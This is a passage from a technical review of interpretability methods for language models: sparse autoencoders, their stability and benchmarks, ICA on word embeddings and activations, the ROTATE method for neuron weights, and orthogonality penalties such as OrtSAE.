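Reconstruction ICA is already an autoencoder, with W as the encoder and its transpose as the decoder, but its linear code cannot be properly sparse when the atoms are not orthogonal. For example, suppose three unit-length atoms lie at 120° to one another, like the red, green and blue of the first section. An input along the first atom has dot products of 1, −0.5 and −0.5 with them, so one active feature produces three non-zero entries.

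### The modern sparse autoencoder

A modern SAE has separate encoder and decoder weights, and a nonlinear function sets most entries of the code to zero:

z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c) and x̂ = Dz + b.

Here E is the encoder matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and the atoms in D have unit length. In the example above, the ReLU turns 1, −0.5, −0.5 into 1, 0, 0. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ). The second term, called an L1 penalty, makes active entries too small. If a single atom fits an input of strength a, the loss (a − z)² + λz is smallest at z = a − λ/2.

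The TopK variant avoids the shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest entries. For example, *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) trains SAEs with 8,192 atoms on 512-dimensional activations and keeps 64, 128 or 256 atoms active. The drawback of TopK is that a simple input gets as many active atoms as a complicated one. Two other variants let the number vary between inputs. BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each atom.

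An SAE's encoder is fast, but it is less accurate than sparse coding. If one or two of the three atoms at 120° are active, each with strength 1, sparse coding with non-negative entries can recover every such code, but a single ReLU layer cannot. The layer's first output must equal 1 whether the first atom is active alone, with the second or with the third, so the encoder's first row must be perpendicular to both the second and third atoms. Only the zero vector is perpendicular to both, because these two atoms span the plane, and a row of zeros gives the same output whether or not the first atom is active.

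### How nearly orthogonal can a large dictionary be?

Coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two atoms, has a lower limit, and so does the average squared cosine. Let G = DᵀD, the n × n matrix of all the cosines, with ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues sum to n, and at most d of them are non-zero because D has only d rows. The squared entries of G have the same sum as the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when d eigenvalues equal n/d, giving n²/d. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the other n(n − 1) entries gives

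average squared cosine ≥ (n − d)/(d(n − 1)).

This is the average form of the Welch bound. It implies the earlier bound on coherence because the largest squared cosine is at least the average.

For 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, a common size for SAEs on the language model Gemma 2 2B, the bound is 0.00042, which corresponds to a typical cosine of about 0.02. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to one, so the expected squared cosine between two random directions is 1/d, or 0.00043. The bound is only 3.5% lower, so random directions do almost as well as the best possible dictionary.

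A dictionary can also have a low average squared cosine and still contain duplicates. If it consists of two copies of the same d perpendicular atoms, each atom has a cosine of 1 with its copy and 0 with every other atom. The average squared cosine then exactly equals the bound, although the coherence is as bad as it can be. In the larger dictionary, pairing every atom with another at a cosine of 0.9 would create 32,768 close pairs, but these would account for only about 3% of the minimum total of squared cosines. An orthogonality penalty can therefore achieve little by lowering the average, and its useful effect has to come from separating the closest pairs.

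### When a sparse code is unique

Close pairs also limit what the classical theory can guarantee. Suppose two different codes, each with at most k active atoms, produce the same input. Their difference v has at most 2k non-zero entries, and Dv = 0. Let vᵢ be the largest of these entries in absolute value. The dot product of Dv with atom i is zero, so vᵢ must cancel the sum of the other entries multiplied by their cosines with that atom. There are at most 2k − 1 others, and none contributes more than μ|vᵢ|, where μ is the coherence. This is impossible if (2k − 1)μ is less than 1, so the code is unique whenever

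k < (1 + 1/μ)/2.

Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that minimising the sum of absolute values then also finds this code.

With 65,536 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, the lowest coherence the Welch bound allows would guarantee uniqueness for up to 24 active atoms. In a random dictionary of this size, the closest pair of atoms has a cosine of roughly 0.13, which reduces the limit to four. A single pair with a cosine of 0.5 reduces it to one. SAEs for language models often use 50 to 300 active atoms, so this theorem does not cover them.

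However, the guarantee covers the worst case, and most inputs don't involve the closest pair. In *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery*, Arpit, Zhou and colleagues (2016) studied how well a single encoder layer recovers independent, non-negative features when the dictionary is known. Their bound depends on the sum of the squared dot products between atoms instead of the largest one, and it improves as the features become sparser. As a rough calculation, if 64 other atoms are active at strength 1, the interference with a given atom is typically √(64 × 0.00042), or 0.16, compared with a signal of 1. A single active neighbour at a cosine of 0.9 would add 0.9.

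### What an optimal dictionary looks like

An SAE must also learn the dictionary. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet under the L1 objective, without assuming that sparse features produced the data.

One condition on two atoms with cosine c is stated in terms of their activities, each with its mean subtracted and then rescaled so that "off" becomes −1. While either atom is off, the range of the other's rescaled values must include −c. Two independent sparse features usually cover the whole range from −1 to 1, so they satisfy the condition at any angle.

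Suppose a "labrador" feature is active only when a "dog" feature is. "Labrador" is then always off when "dog" is off, so the range shrinks to the single value −1, and the condition holds only if the two directions are identical. Even perpendicular directions are not optimal, because of the L1 penalty. If both features have strength 1, using two perpendicular atoms adds 2 to the penalty term, while a single atom halfway between them adds only √2. Since labradors are always dogs, the SAE can replace the "labrador" atom with the halfway one without losing anything. The "dog" atom then stays off for labradors, a fault known as feature absorption.

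Adding atoms makes this worse. One atom pointing straight at a data point always has a lower L1 penalty than two different atoms that sum to it, so with enough atoms, one optimal solution gives every data point its own atom. Features can therefore keep splitting under this objective as the dictionary grows.

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among 14 million pairs on text like the SAE's training data, but did find violations on French, German and computer code, where one feature sometimes fired only when another did. The conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They apply to the L1 objective without the constraints that a ReLU encoder imposes, so they do not directly cover TopK SAEs.

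### Different seeds, different atoms

When Comon's conditions hold, ICA has only one solution, up to order, sign and scale, whereas SAE training can reach many different solutions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the atoms of two SAEs one to one, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted an atom as shared if both matchings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

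Two SAEs with 32,768 atoms for the model Pythia 160M shared 42% of them, and two with 131,072 atoms for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia with different seeds, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The matching threshold is generous, since a cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46°. Overlap fell with more atoms or more active atoms and rose with longer training. SAEs with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. Some unshared atoms had clear meanings, so a single run misses some interpretable features.

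Unshared atoms seem to matter less, however. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and estimated how often each atom reappeared. On average, atoms reappeared about 75% of the time, with many recurring in nearly every run and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable atoms were active less than half as often as the stable ones and mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Deleting unstable atoms reduced reconstruction quality much less than deleting stable ones, even when four times as many were deleted to compensate for their lower activity.

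They also found that the unstable atoms from different runs occupy similar subspaces. They suggest that different runs often produce different axes for the same subspace, which would be the rotation problem on a smaller scale. But the unstable atoms have an effective dimension about 60% that of the whole space, compared with 80% for the stable ones. Similarity between such large subspaces is fairly weak evidence that one run's atoms are a rotated version of another's.

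Lim and colleagues found that atoms with close neighbours were more stable across runs than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. They measured closeness as an atom's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable atom, the stable one had the closer neighbours 82% of the time, while choosing by activation frequency was right only 61% of the time. Matched atoms were active on the same words, with a typical correlation of 0.90, while the second-best match had almost no correlation, so the matches were not just nearby substitutes. Crowded regions may contain important concepts that every run represents in detail. If so, forcing close atoms apart could damage some of the most reproducible features.

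The features an SAE finds depend on the size of its dictionary as well as the seed. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs find a set of features that is unique, complete and indivisible. Adding some atoms from larger SAEs to smaller ones improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAEs had been incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the atoms of the first, and it split an "Einstein" atom into directions for "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They illustrate the effect of dictionary size with three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might use six atoms, one for each colour and one for each shape, with two active for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, with only one active for any input.

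### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a unique set of basic features may exist even though SAEs vary. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K atoms from a fixed dictionary, that no combination of up to 2K atoms comes close to cancelling out, and that the strengths of the active atoms vary freely. Under these assumptions, they prove that no dictionary can represent all the activations exactly with fewer than K active atoms, and that any smaller dictionary that represents them all exactly must sometimes use at least 2K.

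The assumption about strengths rules out the nine-atom solution for coloured shapes, which works only if blue and square always appear in the same proportion. If their strengths vary separately, blue squares fill part of a plane, and no finite set of atoms used one at a time can cover it.

A second theorem covers dictionaries too small to hold every true atom. It guarantees that a nearly optimal dictionary of m atoms recovers each true atom that is frequent enough relative to the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows like √m, so quadrupling the dictionary's size only doubles that number.

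Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two models that turn texts into vectors, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 atoms. About 70% of the atoms in the 4,096-atom SAEs had a match in every larger SAE, again at a cosine of 0.7. SAEs trained on different datasets shared 26–59% of their atoms, while the principal components of the same datasets shared at most 15%. *A Theory of Atomic Features and Four Testable Predictions*, a conference abstract on the same theory, also reports that SAEs for different models share features.

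These results are compatible with low agreement between seeds, because the guaranteed atoms can make up a smaller share of the dictionary as it grows. The guaranteed atoms are the common ones, which fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable atoms are rarer. But the theory is hard to refute, since it is compatible with any amount of disagreement about the remaining atoms.

The theory also predicts that large SAEs recover both "dog" and "labrador", which Dorrell's result rules out. The predictions differ because they assume different objectives. Merging the pair always lowers an L1 penalty, but it helps a TopK SAE only if the SAE has too few active atoms. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, a feature for words beginning with "a" became harder to find as the SAEs grew, then easier again. This pattern disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active atoms as the largest ones,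 which suggests that some splitting comes from too strict a limit on active atoms.

### SAEBench and its reliability

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers compare SAEs by indirect tests. The standard collection is *SAEBench* (2025), and studies of orthogonality penalties use three of its tests:

- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier on the activity of a few atoms to predict a property of the text, such as its language or a person's profession. The score is the classifier's accuracy.
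- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** trains a classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and switches off the atoms most important to one of them. The score is the damage to that classifier minus the damage to the others.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** trains a classifier on biased data, for example with only male doctors, then switches off the atoms most associated with gender. The score is the share of the bias that this removes.

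Chanin, who had helped to build SAEBench, audited these tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026). Chanin measured noise by repeating each test five times on the same SAE for Gemma 2 2B. To measure validity, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from 16,384 known features and compared each SAE's scores with how closely its atoms matched the true directions. The table shows the results for different numbers of atoms used or switched off.

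| Test | Score on the Gemma SAE | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with true recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 atom | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| TPP, 500 atoms | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |
| SCR, 10 atoms | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 atoms | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |

TPP does worse than its row suggests. The correlation was −0.03 with 10 atoms. With 500 atoms, it was even higher for features that the SAEs were too small to learn. TPP and SCR scores with 500 atoms also fell as SAEs trained longer. With 10 atoms, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either test.

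Sparse probing was more reliable, especially in a newer version with 113 datasets instead of five. But similar SAEs were hard to tell apart even with that version. When Chanin compared four variants of one design, a different variant often scored best for each of the three training seeds.

### Trained dictionaries against random ones

A good score also means less if random directions can achieve it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested recovery on artificial data with 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and TopK recovered 43%. The features were unusually crowded, with 20 active at once, which raises the interference from 0.16 to about 0.44 by the earlier rough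 calculation. But crowding alone does not explain the failures, because when all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none.

They then trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while keeping part of each one random. The most successful version required each atom to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and matched full training on a test of editing facts, such as changing the country in which the model places Paris. But these atoms were not really random, because an atom that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that start, far above the 0.02 expected by chance.

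The completely frozen versions are a stricter test. With its atoms frozen in random directions, the SAE explained only 58% of the variance, and its editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60, so full training improves on random directions in both respects. In sparse probing with one atom, however, frozen atoms scored 0.70, the same as full training. Probing uses only the code, and the encoder could still learn, so a frozen random encoder is a fairer comparison. It scored 0.65, and that gap of 0.05 is only slightly larger than the 0.035 difference that Chanin found a single run of this test could reliably detect.

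## Independent component analysis applied to language models

ICA is a simpler way to look for features than an SAE because it needs no large dictionary. Researchers first tried ICA on word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear nearby. Individual coordinates of these vectors rarely mean anything, so embeddings are a simple test of whether people can interpret the directions ICA finds.

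### Finding the odd word out

Musil and Mareček (2022), in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings with Automated Word Intruder Test*, trained 512-dimensional embeddings on English news and parliamentary text, then used FastICA to find 512 components. Some were quite specific, with separate components for years, percentages, basketball scores and the surnames of famous people called David. About 70% of the components were one-sided, with most words near zero and a small group far out in one direction. Musil and Mareček suspect the others are mostly noise.

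Three people tested whether the components were meaningful. They saw the four most extreme words in one direction of a component, plus an intruder from the extreme words of another component. If the four words share a meaning, the intruder should stand out. People found it in 42% of the 1,024 directions, compared with 31% for the original coordinates and 20% for guessing. A score well below 100% is expected, because a one-sided component has only one meaningful direction. If every component had one perfectly clear direction and one meaningless one, people would score about 60%, including lucky guesses.

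On a similar test, GPT-3.5 found the intruder for 467 ICA directions, 292 original coordinates and 274 PCA directions. The gap between ICA and PCA is the most relevant to rotation, because the two methods describe the same whitened data and differ only in how they rotate it.

Musil and Mareček also combined components in embeddings of fiction, multiplying each word's value on a "sound" component by its value on an "animals" component. Words such as "growl", "barking" and "purr" had the highest products. They chose some of their examples by hand, so we don't know how often this works.

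Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, compared four rotations of the same whitened 300-dimensional embeddings. They scored each axis by the distance between an intruder word and the axis's top five words, relative to the distances among those five. ICA scored 1.57, ahead of varimax (an older rotation method) at 1.26, PCA at 1.13 and ZCA at 1.04.

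This score may favour ICA for a reason unrelated to meaning. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) describes a version of the test that picks intruders from the lower half of an axis and measures distances in the ICA coordinates. ICA searches for axes on which a few words have extreme values, so an intruder from the lower half is far from those words whatever they mean, a problem the human test does not have.

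When Yamagiwa and colleagues kept only each word's largest coordinates and set the rest to zero, ICA coordinates gave the best average results on analogy and word-similarity tasks, so a few of them carry much of a word's meaning. "Ferrari", for example, has large values on a cars axis and an Italian axis.

### The same axes in different languages

If ICA finds real structure, separate embeddings of similar material should yield similar axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran it on embeddings trained separately for seven languages, including English, Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, and paired the axes whose values were most correlated across translated words. Many pairs matched well, including axes for first names, ships and the sea, countries, plants and meals. PCA axes matched much less clearly. ICA axes also matched between word embeddings and the language model BERT, and between several image models.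 One image model had learned from captions, so its match with word embeddings is unsurprising, but they highlight two others that also matched them.

These matches are good evidence that the rotation is not arbitrary, but the axes are less universal than the paper's title suggests. When the paired axes were used to translate English words into five other languages, the first guess was right 19% of the time, compared with 1% for PCA and 85% for a rotation fitted directly to translation pairs.

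They then distorted each language's embeddings with a random rotation and rescaling. The fitted rotation fell to 19%, because no rotation can undo the rescaling, while ICA stayed at 19%. ICA is unaffected because whitening removes any invertible linear distortion except a rotation, and the rest of the algorithm then finds that rotation.

ICA reached 43% on another set of embeddings that other researchers had already aligned across languages. Yamagiwa and colleagues attribute the improvement to this alignment. That is unlikely if the alignment was linear, because ICA again scored 43% after a random linear distortion. The two sets of embeddings probably differ in some other way.

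### A baseline for sparse autoencoders

ICA next appeared as a baseline in Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues' *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the papers that made SAEs popular. They trained SAEs on the 512-dimensional residual stream of Pythia-70M and compared the SAE features with single coordinates, random directions, principal components and independent components.

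For each of 150 features per method, GPT-4 wrote an explanation based on five text fragments that strongly activated the feature. GPT-3.5 then used the explanation to predict the feature's activation on each token of ten new fragments, five strongly activating and five random. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

SAE features scored far higher than the alternatives in early layers. ICA, the best of the alternatives, was about as good as SAEs in layer 4, and SAEs had almost no advantage in the last layer. Allowing only a fixed number of ICA or PCA components to be active on each token, as in a sparse code, did little to narrow the gap with SAEs.

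In a separate test, Cunningham and colleagues changed the model's activations to alter which person it named as the recipient of a gift. They needed to change fewer SAE features than principal components to do this. They did not try ICA, so the experiment does not show whether SAEs are also better than ICA here.

Liu and Han argue that the ICA baseline was weak because Cunningham and colleagues used a standard version of FastICA that often fails to converge on language-model activations. Cunningham and colleagues fitted ICA to about four million residual-stream activations, four times as many as Liu and Han later used, so a lack of data does not explain the weak baseline. But Liu and Han demonstrated the convergence problem in detail on GPT-2, not Pythia, so they did not show how much it lowered the original scores.

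### Getting FastICA to converge

ICA Lens modifies FastICA and adds tools for inspecting the results. Liu and Han applied it to GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B Base, using one million residual-stream activations for each layer. By comparison, each SAE in the public Gemma Scope collection was trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens.

The first change is row normalisation, which divides each activation vector by its length before centring and whitening. A few tokens have extremely long activation vectors, which can dominate both the covariances and the measure of non-Gaussianity. If h = As, normalisation divides all of a token's sources by the same number, ‖h‖, and leaves the mixing matrix A unchanged. But it also discards the vector's length, and dividing by a shared number can make independent sources dependent, so Comon's theorem, which assumes independent sources, does not justify this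 practical fix.

The second change relaxes the test for accepting a fit. FastICA normally stops once no component's direction changes much between updates. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, one component that keeps oscillating can make a whole layer fail this test. Liu and Han still accept a failed layer if at least 95% of its components have settled. They keep the rest but mark them as unstable. The table gives the number of GPT-2's 12 layers that passed.

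| Activations | All components must settle | 95% must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 2 | 6 |
| Normalised | 8 | 10 |

Normalisation accounts for most of the increase from 2 layers to 10. The 95% rule lowers the standard for success without improving any component, although the components it saves may still be useful. Convergence is also a weak test of quality. With normalisation, nine layers passed the strict test on only 1,000 activations, barely more than GPT-2's 768 dimensions. With so little data, FastICA can easily settle on directions that look non-Gaussian only by chance.

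The third change is that when a layer still fails, ICA Lens halves the number of components and tries again, down to a minimum of 16. A smaller set can still provide useful directions, but it no longer describes the whole activation.

ICA Lens stores the reading and writing maps from the section on ICA as two matrices. The reading map is R = WK, where K is the whitening matrix and W is the rotation. It gives the component scores, which Liu and Han use to find examples and make predictions. The writing map is the pseudoinverse of R, which equals the ordinary inverse if there are as many components as dimensions. Liu and Han use the writing map's columns to edit activations and to compare components with SAE atoms.

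### Kurtosis and context

In all three models, Liu and Han found that activations were close to Gaussian along random directions, had higher excess kurtosis along the atoms of public SAEs, and had the highest along ICA components. ICA searches for non-Gaussian directions, so its result mainly confirms that the algorithm worked. The SAE result is more informative because the SAEs were not trained to increase kurtosis.

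However, the comparison understates how non-Gaussian SAE features are. Liu and Han measured the dot product with each SAE atom, which is a writing direction, so the result includes interference from overlapping atoms. For ICA, they used the reading directions, which limit such interference. For example, a feature that is active on a share p of tokens, and always equally strong when active, has an excess kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 6, which is 95 when p is 1%. If Gaussian interference made up 90% of the variance along the direction, the kurtosis would fall to about 1.

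High kurtosis could mean only that a component detects a single word. To check this, Liu and Han collected the examples on which each component was most active. They then removed earlier text to find the shortest passage, up to 11 tokens, that kept the component among the 15 strongest. Many components needed only the current token, especially in early layers. Those that needed the most context were often most common in the middle layers.

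Components with higher kurtosis needed less context, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50 across the three models. In GPT-2, a component for the word "after" had a kurtosis of 298 and needed one token. A Gemma component for repeated names with increasing numbers had a kurtosis of 35 and needed about nine tokens.

One likely reason is that features for topics are active more often than features for words. A topic such as law can continue for many tokens, and by the formula above, a feature active on 5% of tokens has a kurtosis of only 15. A search for high kurtosis may therefore favour words over broader themes.

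This may also explain why Cunningham and colleagues found that SAE features with higher kurtosis had somewhat better explanation scores. They report the correlation as 0.24 in their text and 0.15 in their table. A feature that depends on one word is easy to explain from short fragments, so the correlation does not necessarily mean that high-kurtosis features are more important to the model.

### What people could label

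Liu and Han randomly chose 50 converged components from each of three models for expert annotators to label. The annotators read strong and weak examples of each component, proposed a label and wrote prompts to test it. They labelled 142 of the 150 components, 127 with high confidence. The largest group, 54 components, represented particular words, and another 33 represented short phrases. Others responded to literary style, legal citations or a choice between two alternatives.

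One GPT-2 component, labelled "gaming language", scored 21.5 on a prompt giving advice about when to fight a dragon in a video game, but only 0.2 on a prompt with the same sentence structure about leaving before dinner.

Excess kurtosis separated clear components from unclear ones fairly well. Six of the eight unlabeled components had a value of 1.2 or less, compared with only one of the 127 high-confidence components. A value near zero is therefore a useful sign that a component may be meaningless.

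A second expert then wrote new prompts to test the 127 high-confidence labels. These tests supported 121 of them and partly supported the other six. But a supported label could still be too broad. For example, the expert narrowed "Scientific research, Citation" to "scientific reference-title final period", which describes a single punctuation mark in a bibliography. The expert had also seen the original labels before testing them.

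The main gap is that the annotators did not label principal components, random directions or SAE features by the same procedure, so we can't tell how much of the 142 is due to ICA. They also did not measure how much of a component's activity each label explains. Liu and Han call the labels working hypotheses.

Individual tokens usually activate several kinds of component at once. Liu and Han gave GPT-2 a paragraph that used "bank" twice for a financial institution and twice for a riverside. The four occurrences had identical embeddings, but later layers added components for finance, water, sitting or place, depending on the preceding text. Finance components were still active at the last "bank", in the phrase "then a bank of earth". The text just before it was about a financial bank, and "of earth" came only afterwards.

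### Comparison with sparse autoencoders

Liu and Han compared ICA with SAEs on two tests from SAEBench. In sparse probing, which predicts a property of a text from a few features, ICA was competitive with public SAEs and consistently beat PCA. The advantage over PCA is good evidence that ICA's choice of rotation helps. The comparison with SAEs is harder to judge, because Chanin found in an audit that small differences on this test are unreliable.

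The second test, targeted probe perturbation, switches off the features most associated with one class and checks whether the other classes are unaffected. ICA did better than public SAEs when the researchers switched off a small or medium number of features, but SAEs matched and sometimes beat it at larger numbers. This is partly because ICA has far fewer components than an SAE has atoms. An SAE may spread a class over many narrow atoms, so removing a few has little effect. Each ICA component removes more, so removing many soon damages other classes.

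The result is only weak evidence that ICA components are closer to the model's true features, because ICA's advantage is at the smaller numbers, where Chanin's audit found the scores uninformative. Liu and Han acknowledge this and say the test should not be interpreted alone.

They also found the SAE atom closest to each ICA writing direction. Most matches were moderate. Among the labelled GPT-2 components, the cosines ranged from 0.10 to 0.75, with a median of 0.44, and the other two models had similar results. By a rough calculation, the nearest of 30,000 random directions in GPT-2's space would have a cosine of about 0.15, so the median match is well above chance. It is still below the cosine of 0.7 that researchers often require when matching atoms between SAEs.

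In a sentence about depositing a cheque, SAE features mostly peaked on single tokens, while some ICA components stayed active across "bank", "deposit", "check", "withdraw" and "cash". This fits the two methods' objectives, since an SAE has to reconstruct each token from a few features and ICA has no such limit.

If a layer represents many more features than dimensions, ICA must miss most of them or combine several in one component. Liu and Han therefore recommend ICA as a quick first look rather than a replacement for SAEs. Their published tests cover only small models, though Liu has also posted a fit for the larger Qwen 3.5 9B on Hugging Face.

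### Rotating a single neuron's weights

ICA Lens measures kurtosis over a large sample of activations. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applies the same idea to a neuron's weights, without running the model on any text. Its method, ROTATE, works on the neurons in a transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Each neuron has input weights, which determine when it is active, and output weights, which it adds to the residual stream.

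Let w be one of these weight vectors, and let U be the matrix that converts the model's final activations into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The product wU gives one score per token. If a neuron promotes a single concept, a few related tokens should have extreme scores and the rest should be near zero, so the scores should have high kurtosis. In two earlier language models, the median neuron already known to represent a single concept had higher kurtosis than 90% or 95% of random neurons in the same layers.

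For a neuron with several concepts, ROTATE looks for a nearby vector v = wR with higher kurtosis, where R is an orthogonal matrix. It minimises

−λ log(1 + kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w).

The first term rewards high kurtosis, and the second keeps v close to the original weights. R is a Householder reflection, one of the constructions from the first section, so it is not strictly a rotation. Using two reflections, which make a true rotation, gave almost the same results.

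The orthogonality constraint excludes no direction here, because a reflection can turn w into any other vector of the same length and neither term of the objective depends on length. Only the cosine term ties v to the neuron. In ICA, by contrast, orthogonality stops different components from converging on the same source.

ROTATE prevents such repetition in another way. After finding one vector, which Avrahamy and colleagues call a vocabulary channel, it masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and searches again, 50 times in all. Without masking, repeated searches mostly found the same channel. The method also has to mask tokens that rarely appeared in the model's training data, because their unusual vectors produce high kurtosis that doesn't reflect meaning. The final channels are not perpendicular, with an average absolute cosine of 0.22 at the best settings in a preliminary search.

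Processing every neuron in a layer of Gemma 2 2B takes about four hours on one GPU. Four runs from different random starts produced similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs.

As a comparison, Avrahamy and colleagues took the 15 features of a public SAE that were most aligned with each neuron's weights. They used two tests:

- **Faithfulness:** a language model writes 40 sentences that fit a channel's description and 40 that do not. The channel passes if the first set activates the neuron significantly more.
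- **Completeness:** a language model reads a text that activates the neuron and chooses the best explanation from five descriptions, only one of which belongs to the neuron's most relevant channel. Guessing gives 0.20.

The table compares ROTATE with the better of two sets of SAE descriptions for each test.

| Model and layer | Faithfulness: ROTATE | Faithfulness: SAE | Completeness: ROTATE | Completeness: SAE |
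|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.49 |

ROTATE did better in every case, though more than half of its Gemma channels failed the faithfulness test. The comparison somewhat favours ROTATE, because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct activations rather than explain a neuron's weights, and ROTATE had 50 channels to choose from instead of 15. ROTATE finds the channels without data, but describing them requires texts that activate the neuron, in addition to the top tokens.

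Removing a channel from a neuron's output weights reduced that channel's tokens by 87–90% in text the model generated from those weights. Removing a different channel slightly increased the first channel's tokens. These results suggest that the channels have largely separate effects.

In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97% of the channels' top tokens were outside the neuron's own top 200. Their median position in the neuron's ranking was about 122,000 out of 256,000. Avrahamy and colleagues see this as evidence that ROTATE finds concepts that are hidden in the raw weights. But in some channels, the search for high kurtosis could also have added concepts that have little connection to the neuron.

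They also tried FastICA on the vectors of the tokens most and least similar to each neuron. It scored 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.18 for completeness, no better than chance. The test covered only 40 neurons and used ICA very differently from ICA Lens, so it is not evidence against applying ICA to activations.

ROTATE can find only concepts that correspond to particular tokens. Neurons that track a token's position or adjust the model's confidence may have no such concepts, and Avrahamy and colleagues say the method does not cover these neurons.

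## Orthogonality penalties in sparse autoencoders

An SAE has too many atoms for all of them to be perpendicular, so some researchers instead add a training loss term that penalizes similar atoms. They hope to correct feature absorption and feature composition, which both result from training the SAE to use few active atoms and tend to leave similar atoms in the dictionary.

### Absorption and composition

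Absorption can happen when one feature implies another. The token "elephant" always starts with E, so an SAE could represent it with two active atoms, one for the initial letter and one for the word. It can use only one by adding the "starts with E" direction to the "elephant" atom and leaving the letter atom inactive. The reconstruction is just as good, but the letter atom then fires on words that start with E except "elephant". Someone who reads only the letter atom's strongest examples would not notice the gap.

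Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this fault and reproduced it with artificial activations generated from four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four atoms recovered all of them. They then let feature 1 occur only together with feature 0, while keeping feature 1's overall frequency the same. The atom for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present, and the atom for feature 1 became the sum of both directions. The fault came from this co-occurrence rather than from overlap between directions, since the true features were perpendicular throughout.

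Absorption also happens in the language model Gemma 2 2B. One SAE for layer 3 has an atom that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short", which has its own atom. Switching off the "short" atom damaged the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than switching off any other atom. After the researchers removed that atom's component along the "starts with S" direction, switching the atom off made little difference. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more often in larger and sparser SAEs.

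Composition merges features that don't imply each other. For example, an SAE can use a single "red square" atom instead of separate atoms for "red" and "square".

If two perpendicular features have equal strength, the merged atom lies halfway between them and has a cosine of 0.71 with each. "Red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.5 with each other because both contain the red feature, even if the separate atoms disappear. A penalty on cosines can therefore detect many mergers, but not one where no other atom is similar to the merged atom, for example when a single atom replaces two features that always occur together.

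Absorption in a real model can also involve much smaller overlaps. The "short" atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the letter direction, about a fifth of the main letter atom's, but it contributed a similar amount along that direction because its activation was about five times as large. An atom can therefore be almost perpendicular to the letter direction, at 83°, and still replace the main letter atom's contribution.

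### The OrtSAE penalty

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalise each atom's similarity to its closest neighbour. At every training step, their method divides the atoms at random into equal chunks. For each atom, it finds the largest cosine with any other atom in the same chunk and squares it. The penalty is the average of these squares, and the training loss is

reconstruction error + 0.25 × penalty + a small term that revives unused atoms.

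If "red", "square" and "red square" were the only atoms in a chunk, each atom's largest cosine with another would be 0.71, so the penalty would be 0.5. Replacing "red square" with a feature perpendicular to both "red" and "square" would reduce the penalty to zero.

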